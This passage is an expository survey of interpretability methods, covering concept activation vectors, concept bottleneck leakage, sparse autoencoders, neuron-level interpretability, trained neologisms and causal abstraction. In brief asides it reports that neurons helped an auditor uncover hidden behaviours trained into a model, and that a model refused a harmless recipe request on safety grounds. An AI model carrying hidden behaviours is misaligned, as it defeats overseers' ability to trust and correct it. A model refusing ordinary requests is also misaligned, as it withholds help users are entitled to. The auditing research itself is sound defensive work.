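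Sometimes it is enough to know which part of an image influenced a prediction. When the heatmaps of Lapuschkin and colleagues highlighted a copyright tag in photographs of horses, the developer did not need to know whether the classifier had responded to the tag's letters or their colour, since neither has anything to do with horses. Pixels can therefore be adequate features for checking whether a model relies on the object at all, but not for finding out what it has learned about the object.

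### The reader and the task

Marconato and colleagues also compare how a doctor and a patient might read a medical explanation. The term "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that covers a surface of the body) may be essential to the doctor and gibberish to the patient. They conclude that interpretability is "inherently subjective". "Relative to the reader" would be more accurate, since whether a particular patient knows the term is a fact that anyone can check by asking.

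Some readers find plainer features less useful. To evaluate Pyreal, Zytek and colleagues asked 94 people to rate the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5. Each person saw explanations for one dataset in the model's form and for another in the readable form. Among people with no experience in real estate, those with little experience of data rated the readable form 3.06 on average and the model's form 2.40. One of them asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Those with more experience of data preferred the model's form, by 3.01 to 2.73. Ratings of usefulness don't test understanding, however, and the two groups had only 28 and 36 members.

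People who worked in real estate rated the two forms of the housing explanations almost equally, at 2.88 for the readable form and 2.72 for the model's. They knew what a median income or a neighbourhood was, but part of the problem was that the data described blocks of houses, so the prediction did not match their usual task of pricing individual houses.

The task also matters when measuring how well people understand features. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 people to rate features used in hiring, medicine and lending. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "I know what this feature measures". Their answers fell into two related groups, one about what the feature is and how it is measured, and the other about whether it is a sensible basis for predicting the outcome. A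 single scale fitted the answers much worse. Answering the second kind of question requires knowing the task, because a credit score may be a sensible basis for a loan decision but a poor one for a diagnosis.

The scale measures what people believe they understand, which may be more than they actually understand. One of its three statements about the outcome also covers whether the feature's influence is fair, which is separate from whether people understand it. An applicant may understand exactly why a postcode helps to predict missed mortgage payments and still object to its use. Rossberg and colleagues had rejected a focus group's proposal to rate fairness because they did not consider it part of understanding.

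In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe understandability as "not an expertise-independent property" and recommend averaging the ratings of a sample of the intended readers. They used such averages to choose features for a model that predicts smoking, replacing "Gtp" and "serum creatinine" with age and weight. Ratings from a panel of liver specialists might well have led to the opposite choice.

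It is therefore best to treat interpretability as depending on the reader and the task as well as the feature. The tutorial can call images and texts interpretable without naming a reader because almost everyone can look at a picture or read a familiar language, but for a medical term or a standardised number of bedrooms, the reader must be specified. Even a feature that suits both reader and task may have little to do with the model's behaviour, as with the patches of a sepia photograph. To explain the label on the red sports car, a method would need features such as "red" and "sporty". These are not input features, so if the model uses them, it must compute them from the pixels.

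## Concepts found inside the model

If the sports-car model relies on "red", its activations in some layer between the pixels and the label should differ between red things and other things. Some methods look for this difference using a concept that a person chose in advance, while others find patterns in the activations first and a person names them later.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues implement their mapping g, from a model's state to human concepts, with concept activation vectors (CAVs). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether "striped" matters to a network's "zebra" score. She collects pictures of striped things, which need not include zebras or come from the training data, and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. If the layer has m neurons, each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space.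 A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

She can now calculate how the zebra score would change if a photograph's activations moved slightly in the striped direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, v is the CAV, and h is the rest of the network, which computes the zebra score from those activations. S is a directional derivative, the rate of change of the score along v. The gradient is taken with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

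A made-up layer with two neurons, whose activations are u and w, illustrates this. Random pictures leave both activations near 0, while striped pictures cluster around (3, 4). The boundary halfway between is the line 3u + 4w = 12.5, and the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it is (0.6, 0.8). The rest of the network computes the zebra score as 10u − w². The gradient is then (10, −2w), which gives S = 6 − 1.6w.

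| Zebra photograph (u, w) | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (10, −4) | 2.8 |
| (4, 3) | (10, −6) | 1.2 |
| (2, 3) | (10, −6) | 1.2 |
| (3, 4) | (10, −8) | −0.4 |

S is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The negative value for the last photograph means that moving its activations further in the striped direction would slightly lower its zebra score. It does not mean that the photograph lacks stripes, since all four lie on the striped side of the boundary. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so it would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were all 0.001.

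Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Swapping two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25, so random concepts should score 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore relearn each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had a high score for zebras. With 500 runs, an average only slightly above 0.5 can pass, so the effect of a concept that passes may be consistent but small.

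In two widely used image classifiers, some of the concepts that passed were obvious, such as red for fire engines. "Female" also passed for the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained on gender labels. The most useful result came from a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. She could say this because the explanation used a term from her field, which a heatmap of the retina would not have done.

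### When a vector means more than its label

A CAV is named after the pictures collected for it, but the vector can also capture anything else those pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew what determined each label. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour did not affect that label. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, so a step towards one was partly a step towards the other.

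A concept's apparent influence can also depend on the layer tested. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another, even though linear classifiers could recognise crosses from the activations of every layer with over 93% accuracy. In a network for ordinary photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found complete disagreement like this in about 2% of the combinations of class and concept they tested, and at least a fair amount of disagreement in 14%.

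The comparison pictures matter too. On photographs of skin lesions, classifiers separating a medical concept from random images were right only 50–65% of the time, which is close to guessing. Nicolson and colleagues got better vectors by comparing lesions that had a feature, such as irregular streaks, with lesions that experts had labelled as lacking it. But this changes what the vector means, because it now distinguishes streaks from no streaks rather than streaks from everything else. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether vectors for related concepts are similar. An analyst should probably also report which pictures she used on both sides, because the word "striped" alone doesn't specify the concept she tested.

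### Models that predict the concepts first

An ordinary network need not use the concepts that an analyst tests, but developers design a concept bottleneck model to use concepts they have chosen. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes these models as having two parts. One predicts named concepts from the input, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and the other predicts the label, such as "cat", from those concepts alone. Training requires examples labelled with both concepts and classes, although a model trained on images and text can sometimes supply the concept labels. A user can read the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see whether the predicted label changes.

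Restricting a model to predict from a list of named concepts usually lowers its accuracy, because the list seldom contains everything that helps to predict the label. Training can get around this restriction through leakage, in which a concept's value includes information that the concept's name does not describe.

A model that has to tell cats from rabbits might have "whiskers" as its only concept. Both animals have whiskers, so the correct value is 1 for both and the concept should be useless. But the first part of the model predicts the concept as a number between 0 and 1, and the second part predicts the animal from that number. If the two parts train together, the first can learn to output 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for rabbits, and the second can learn to answer "cat" above 0.8. The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from something other than whiskers, perhaps the ears, but a user who sees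 that the model detects whiskers in every picture might conclude that whiskers are its evidence for cats. If the user corrects a rabbit's value from 0.7 to 1, the model changes its answer to "cat".

Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but the model would lose its ability to tell the animals apart. Some of a bottleneck model's accuracy may therefore depend on leakage. Rounding does not always prevent leakage, because a model with many concepts can still convey extra information by getting some of them wrong in a regular pattern.

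Other developers accept that the concepts are insufficient and add a side channel, a set of extra values that reach the final part of the model without going through the concepts. Debot and Marra argue that such models can be interpretable in two separate ways. Representation interpretability requires the prediction to depend only on quantities that a person understands. Functional interpretability requires a readable formula for turning those quantities into a label, such as a short rule or a weighted sum. A model could compute the answer in its side channel and then use a weighted sum that gives that value all the weight. The formula would be readable, but it would refer to a number without a meaning. Another model might use only named concepts but combine them in a neural network that nobody can follow.

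A simple formula can even make a model depend more on its side channel. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts with a single threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. A model restricted to weighted sums therefore needs the side channel to supply the missing combinations, even though the two concepts already determine the label.

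To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra replaced the side channel with values unrelated to the input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They called the result the Sidechannel Independence Score. Models trained only for accuracy got low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for relying on the side channel. In a linear model that judged whether faces were young, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. This made the model easier to read, and its accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty.

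The score is less precise than Debot and Marra report. They give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases, but the inequality they use gives roughly 56% to 64%. Unbalanced data can inflate the score. A lender's model that refuses 90% of applicants and makes every decision through its side channel could still score 90% if it refuses everyone once the side channel is off.

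### Features from a sparse autoencoder

CAVs and concept bottlenecks both need a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, usually from a language model. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few ingredients:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant vector. The numbers fᵢ are the feature values, which can't be negative and which the autoencoder computes afresh for every input. There are usually many more features than neurons in the layer. In a common version, where each direction has length 1, training minimises

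‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. The second penalty leaves only a small fraction of the features active on any one token (a word or part of a word), according to 2024 work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the zebra example exactly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third alone, at a lower penalty of 5λ. The third direction is also that of the "striped" CAV, but the autoencoder was trained without a label for stripes, so a person looking at the result sees only that feature 3 has the value 5.

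Features are labelled after they are found. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects the inputs on which a feature is most active and can use a language model to name what they have in common. The software then estimates how much each feature affects the output. In an illustrative example, a developer wants to know why an emotion classifier makes mistakes. The words that influenced its predictions look plausible, but the discovered features suggest that the model does not separate fear from sadness. The developer checks the data and finds that two sources had numbered the emotions differently.

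But a plausible label is weak evidence that a model has learned something. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in emotional situations, and standard statistics found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A random network has learned nothing, so any sensible-looking features must come from patterns in the inputs or from the labeller seeing meaning that isn't there. Features found in trained networks can still be meaningful, but Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. One obvious alternative is that the same method would have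 found an equally good feature in a network with random weights.

### Can people understand single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

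Cammarata (October 2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. He now blames flaws in the early image classifier's design and weak tools for studying it. After he applied later design improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, people could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none.

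In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture of functions developed from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

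Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to other voyages, and whether that is one job or three depends partly on how one defines a job.

Anthropic's research offers a way to make the decision less arbitrary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs, it is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a single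 fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

The "John" neuron has a predictable effect, but the programs and apostles that activate it don't form an ordinary human category. The neuron is understandable in the sense that a person can describe it briefly, which is a weaker requirement than matching a human concept.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test such descriptions directly. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text is rarely related to what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its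 description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the part of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons could control its behaviour on a grammar task. If neurons are as sparse as these features and about as easy to describe, there is less reason to use a second network that only approximates the first.

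Even so, a model made of understandable neurons can be very hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 entries is too long for a person to read, even if every entry is clear. The child-welfare model, with its 400 features, has the same problem on a far smaller scale. However, a particular question, like the one about grammar, may involve far fewer neurons.

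inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate itself. All these results also come from open models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the companies knows how far they apply to closed models with unpublished designs. On present evidence, the old view that most neurons are hopeless mixtures looks wrong, at least for open models, but the estimate of 90% is still provisional.

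### Choosing concepts or discovering them

A developer who already knows what to look for generally does better by training a classifier on labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but in most cases did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire has deployed features from autoencoders with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data, according to Goodfire's list of its research. But such features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations, according to the description of *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell.

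Discovery is more useful for finding what nobody suspected, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

But a discovered feature may get the wrong name. The automatic description of the "John" neuron covers only what activates it, so it doesn't mention "John". A concept that matters to the reader may also have no single feature. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, reports that "rabbit" in vision models covers several dimensions, with the ears and face in different places. A search through single features could find ears and faces but miss the rabbit. An analyst who collects pictures of rabbits can at least look for a direction that separates them from other things.

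The two approaches work best in sequence. A discovered feature suggests a hypothesis, such as "this classifier uses copyright tags". The developer can then test it as Kim and colleagues would, using new pictures with and without tags. The pictures need to be new so that the hypothesis isn't tested on the same examples that suggested it.

### New words for machine concepts

Both approaches describe a model's concept with a word people already use. Hewitt and colleagues think this is a mistake because machine concepts probably differ from human ones, as with the "sentiment neuron". A new word would avoid confusing the two and, unlike a full description of a circuit, could be short enough to reuse and combine with other words.

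One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In one experiment, researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, score its own answers, and then trained a word, written "good_M", to stand for the answers it scored highly. When asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" recipe, it refused on safety grounds. Although the researchers had not trained the word in the negative, it combined with "not" much as an ordinary word does. The effect on the scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

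Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may always be possible to describe a new concept at length in existing words, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. This concession makes their claim weaker than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, because if a paragraph of ordinary English can convey a machine concept, new words are a convenience, though perhaps an important one.

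A later experiment supports the weaker claim. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and asked the model to describe in English what each word meant. They then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target, and the English descriptions moved them 83% of the way. The first synonym the model offered moved them only 25% of the way. People already had all these concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how well English would convey a concept that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study of such concepts, in which four world-class chess players learned new patterns from the program AlphaZero. This suggests that people can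 at least acquire them.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then reduced the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" had a similar effect on Gemini, another Google model, which had never been given the new word. A person who found "lack" in a list of a model's features would know the word but would have no reason to think it meant "brief".

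## Testing whether model and person mean the same thing by a concept

The researchers could check what Gemma meant by "lack" by counting the sentences in its answers. An analyst who finds a feature labelled "striped" or "whiskers" needs a similar check, ideally one that works for any concept. Several formal proposals compare two ways of reaching an answer. One is to run the model and translate its output into the person's words. The other is to translate the input into the person's words and let the person work out the answer.

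### Two routes to one answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let m be the model, h the way the user reasons, and τ a translation from the model's values to the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user, through that translation, if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

They call this property inference equivariance. Their example is a model with two unnamed input features and one unnamed output. The objects are 0s and 1s, some of them red, and an analyst guesses that X₁ means "one", X₂ means "red" and the output Y means "even".

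| Object | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the second object, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even: yes". On the other route, (0, 0) is first translated as "one: no, red: no". A person who knows that the object is either a 0 or a 1 concludes that it is a 0, and therefore even. The two routes agree, as they do for the other objects. The Latin "unum" would work as well as "one" for a user who reads Latin.

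Suppose the analyst translates both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 as "one: yes". When the input is a 0, the person reads that it is a one and calls it odd, but the model's output still translates as "even". The two answers differ, so the translation is wrong.

Some wrong translations still pass this test. Whether a number is even has nothing to do with its colour, so the analyst could call X₂ "blue", or use "red" for the objects that aren't red, and the routes would still agree for every object. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require a translation to be sound, meaning that any object that fits the original word must also fit the translated one. "Red" can become "rubrum" but not "unum", because a red 0 is not a one. To check this, the analyst needs objects whose colour somebody already knows.

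In another example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model has two internal concepts with the Latin names "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one). It switches "unum" on for a 0 and then correctly predicts that the number is even. If the analyst translates "unum" as "zero", the two routes agree, but anyone who reads the name as ordinary Latin will think the model has seen a 1. Training on odd and even labels alone can't prevent this swap, because the answers are right either way. Barbiero and colleagues suggest checking which objects switch each concept on and then exchanging the names.

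### Degrees of interpretability and the cost of checking

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some way of reasoning will make the two routes agree. This is a weak claim, since that way of reasoning may be beyond any real user. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo suggested in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Barbiero and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of this idea, but it covers only correctness and leaves out efficiency.

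They also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, because the routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. Suppose a loan applicant believes that the lender approves anyone with at least two of the three merits. She would be right about six of the eight kinds of applicant and wrong about the two with a steady income and just one other merit. The model is 75% interpretable to her only if those two kinds make up a quarter of real applicants. If they make up most of them, she will usually be wrong.

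Eight cases are easy to check, but a picture of 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking only the training examples would be quick, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model and the person agree on new ones.

The proposed solution is to check concepts instead of pixels. If the output depends on only ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check. This check works only if the ten concepts include everything that affects the output, and lists of named concepts seldom do. It also covers only the step from concepts to output. Someone still has to check that the model assigns the right concepts to each picture, and the number of possible pictures hasn't changed.

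Post-hoc methods that replace the model with a simpler stand-in, as LIME does, need two checks. The stand-in has to agree with the model, and the user's reasoning has to agree with the stand-in. If each agreement holds for 90% of inputs, the user might predict the model's output correctly for as few as 80%.

### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues focus on the step from input to concepts. They imagine giving a person a set of knobs, one for each concept she understands, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture. She turns one knob at a time and watches a row of displays that show the model's internal values. If a display changes only when she turns the size knob, she can name it "size".

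They call the model's representation aligned with hers if it meets two conditions:

- No mixing: each display depends on only one knob. While that knob stays still, turning the others has no effect on the display.
- Steady direction: as she turns the knob up, the display always rises or always falls, apart from random noise.

Researchers call the no-mixing condition disentanglement, and have often linked it to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues show that it is not enough. In this made-up example, all three displays depend on size alone:

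| Size knob | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 10 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Display B | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Display C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Only display A is aligned. Its steps are uneven, but a higher number always means a larger object. Display B has a different number for every size, so it contains all the information about size. But a person who sees it fall from 50 to 10 would need a look-up table to know that the object has grown. Display C shows the same number for sizes 2 and 4.

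Alignment also rules out concept leakage, since an aligned "whiskers" value could not vary with the shape of an animal's ears. But a steady direction makes sense only for quantities that can increase or decrease. For others, such as an object's position, Marconato and colleagues allow several displays to represent one concept together if the person can anticipate how they will change. They concede that no formula determines which changes a person can anticipate, and suggest user studies to find out.

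An explanation can be aligned without being faithful. It is aligned if its concepts mean what the reader takes them to mean, and faithful if they correctly describe what the model relied on. For example, the reader may understand "size" exactly as the explanation intends it, but the explanation is unfaithful if it attributes a prediction to size when the model relied on colour.

Perfect alignment between the model's concepts and the user's isn't always necessary. If a model judges whether apples are ripe, its "red" should match the user's, but its "blue" can mean anything as long as it never appears in an explanation. Even when concepts are aligned, readers can misunderstand them if the readers are distracted or have too many concepts to follow.

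### Three premises for a user with limits

The definition of inference equivariance leaves out how much effort the user needs. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, include it. They consider a user who has a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity to process information, and propose that a model is interpretable to this user under three premises:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If enlarging an apple makes it "bigger" to the user, the model's value for "size" must also go up, though it doesn't matter by how much.
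- The concepts fix the output. Turning an apple upside down makes it no less round and no larger, so if "round" and "small" are the only concepts, the model must still call it an apple. Changing the background must not matter either.
- The user can process the way in which the model combines the concepts. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if every condition is clear.

Barbiero and colleagues express each premise as a property that should stay the same when something else changes, which gives them a way to measure violations. For example, a user might be able to follow only weighted sums. A function f of a concept c fits this limit if averaging its values on either side of c always gives back its value at c:

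f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

A straight line passes this test, but c² fails because its average is c² + δ² instead of c². The loan model also fails. If b and c both go up by δ in one case and both go down by δ in the other, the average score is 2a + 3bc + 3δ² instead of 2a + 3bc.

This seems strict for such a short formula, when a weighted sum of a thousand concepts would pass. The averaging test restricts the form of a function but not its length. To limit length, Barbiero and colleagues have a separate test that checks whether the output ignores a given concept. Someone applying the third premise has to decide which of these limits fits the actual user.

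They allow for this choice by letting developers change the premises to suit the user. They report that language models built on their premises performed as well as comparable opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The result is encouraging, but it concerns interpretability as the premises define it, and a real user may need more.

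### Same answers, different reasoning

A person and a model can reach the same answers for different reasons. Suppose an applicant believes that the lender approves anyone with a long credit history and no missed payments, and that income doesn't count. She would predict all eight of the loan model's decisions correctly, although the model adds 2 points for a steady income. If the lender lowered the approval threshold from 3 points to 2, she would wrongly expect the model to refuse an applicant who had only a steady income.

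In an appendix to *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues accept that full interpretability requires more than matching the data and the answers. The user should also be able to predict the results after changing the model's parameters.

Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to compare reasoning. Researchers change a value inside the model, make the corresponding change in a simpler algorithm, and check whether the results still match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm has three steps:

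1. B₁: are the first two shapes the same?
2. B₂: are the last two shapes the same?
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

Suppose a neural network is given two circles and two squares, and correctly outputs "yes". A researcher who thinks certain activations represent B₂, whether the last two shapes match, runs the network again on an input whose last two shapes differ, and copies only those activations into the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change to "no". The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

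A network trained on this task matched the algorithm, but no group of neurons corresponded directly to B₁ or B₂. To find the match, the researchers had to rotate the space of activations, looking along new directions that combine several neurons.

Changing values inside the model can also reveal faults that the name transfer game misses. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a person who knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A model might have aligned values for temperature and colour but no connection between them. If the person heats the metal in the picture, both values change as she expects, but if she raises the temperature value inside the model, the colour value stays the same, even though she understands a change in temperature to change the colour.

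*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under such changes does not by itself establish where in the model each of the algorithm's variables is represented. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), more than one translation can succeed for the same model and algorithm.

### When the translation does the work

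A sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any model pass the test. Suppose the inputs are coloured 0s and 1s, and a model outputs 1 for red digits and 0 for all others. An analyst claims that the model recognises even numbers, and translates every red digit as "one: no" and every other digit as "one: yes". A person who reads these translations will call exactly the red digits even. If the analyst also translates the model's output of 1 as "even" and 0 as "not even", the model will agree with the person on every input, although it responds only to colour. Checking whether the translation is sound would reveal the error, but only if somebody tested a red 1, which is wrongly translated as "one: no", or a 0 in another colour, which is wrongly translated as "one: yes".

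The same problem arises in causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares all four shapes in a single step and never uses B₂. A translation can still reconstruct B₂ from B₁ and the final answer, and if we allow that translation, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. They conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow.

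Allowing any reversible translation makes the question trivial. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can then match any algorithm under a few assumptions, mainly that the network solves the task, no layer loses information about the input, and every layer can still lead to every possible output.

In their experiments, they went further than the proof and also found matches in networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to pick one. With a flexible translation, language models whose weights were still random matched this algorithm in 100% of tests. With a rotation, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

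The random models could not do the task, so the translation was evidently doing it. That is a good reason to allow only simple translations, but Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to decide how simple they should be. Some networks seem to represent information in ways that a rotation can't reveal, so researchers could miss something real under a strict limit.

Even simple translations can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that English does not have, in which a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but it may represent gender in one direction and verb number in another. A simple translation can connect the two, which makes the model appear to follow the rule.

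Suppose, for example, that a model has a value g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on anything. The model writes "is" if another value, n, is negative and "are" if n is positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. The translation keeps g and replaces n with n − g.

| Subject | g | n | Translated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
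| The woman | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) |

The researcher now copies the first translated value from "the woman" into "the man", which gives (1, 0). Translating back adds g to the second value, so n becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because of the translation.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found this one in the language model Pythia-1b, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. It did no harm, because nobody believes in the rule. Addition was a more worrying case, because a model could plausibly carry a one as people do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of translation found a "carry" feature, and changing it had the correct effect. When the researchers replaced the feature's value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, the answer changed from 91 to 81.

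But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that contained the feature, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. A model that depended on the feature should have done much worse, although this doesn't prove that the feature was unused, because the model could have compensated in some other way. The researchers could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry could not do. They conclude that matching the algorithm under such changes is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

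To guard against these mistakes, an analyst can choose the permitted translations in advance, repeat the test on a network with random weights, and remove the supposed feature to see whether performance drops. Geiger and colleagues would also judge a translation by how well it generalises and predicts. New examples of the same kind are too weak a test, because the random language models scored perfectly on examples that had not been used to fit the translation. Sentences of a different form would be a harder test.

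A translation that passes all these tests may still be of little use to a person because, as Marconato and colleagues note, causal abstraction does not require anyone to be able to follow the translation. A network could match the three-step algorithm through a rotation of thousands of activations, and a user looking at those activations still could not tell whether the two shapes were the same.

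## Explanation as a collection of contributing features

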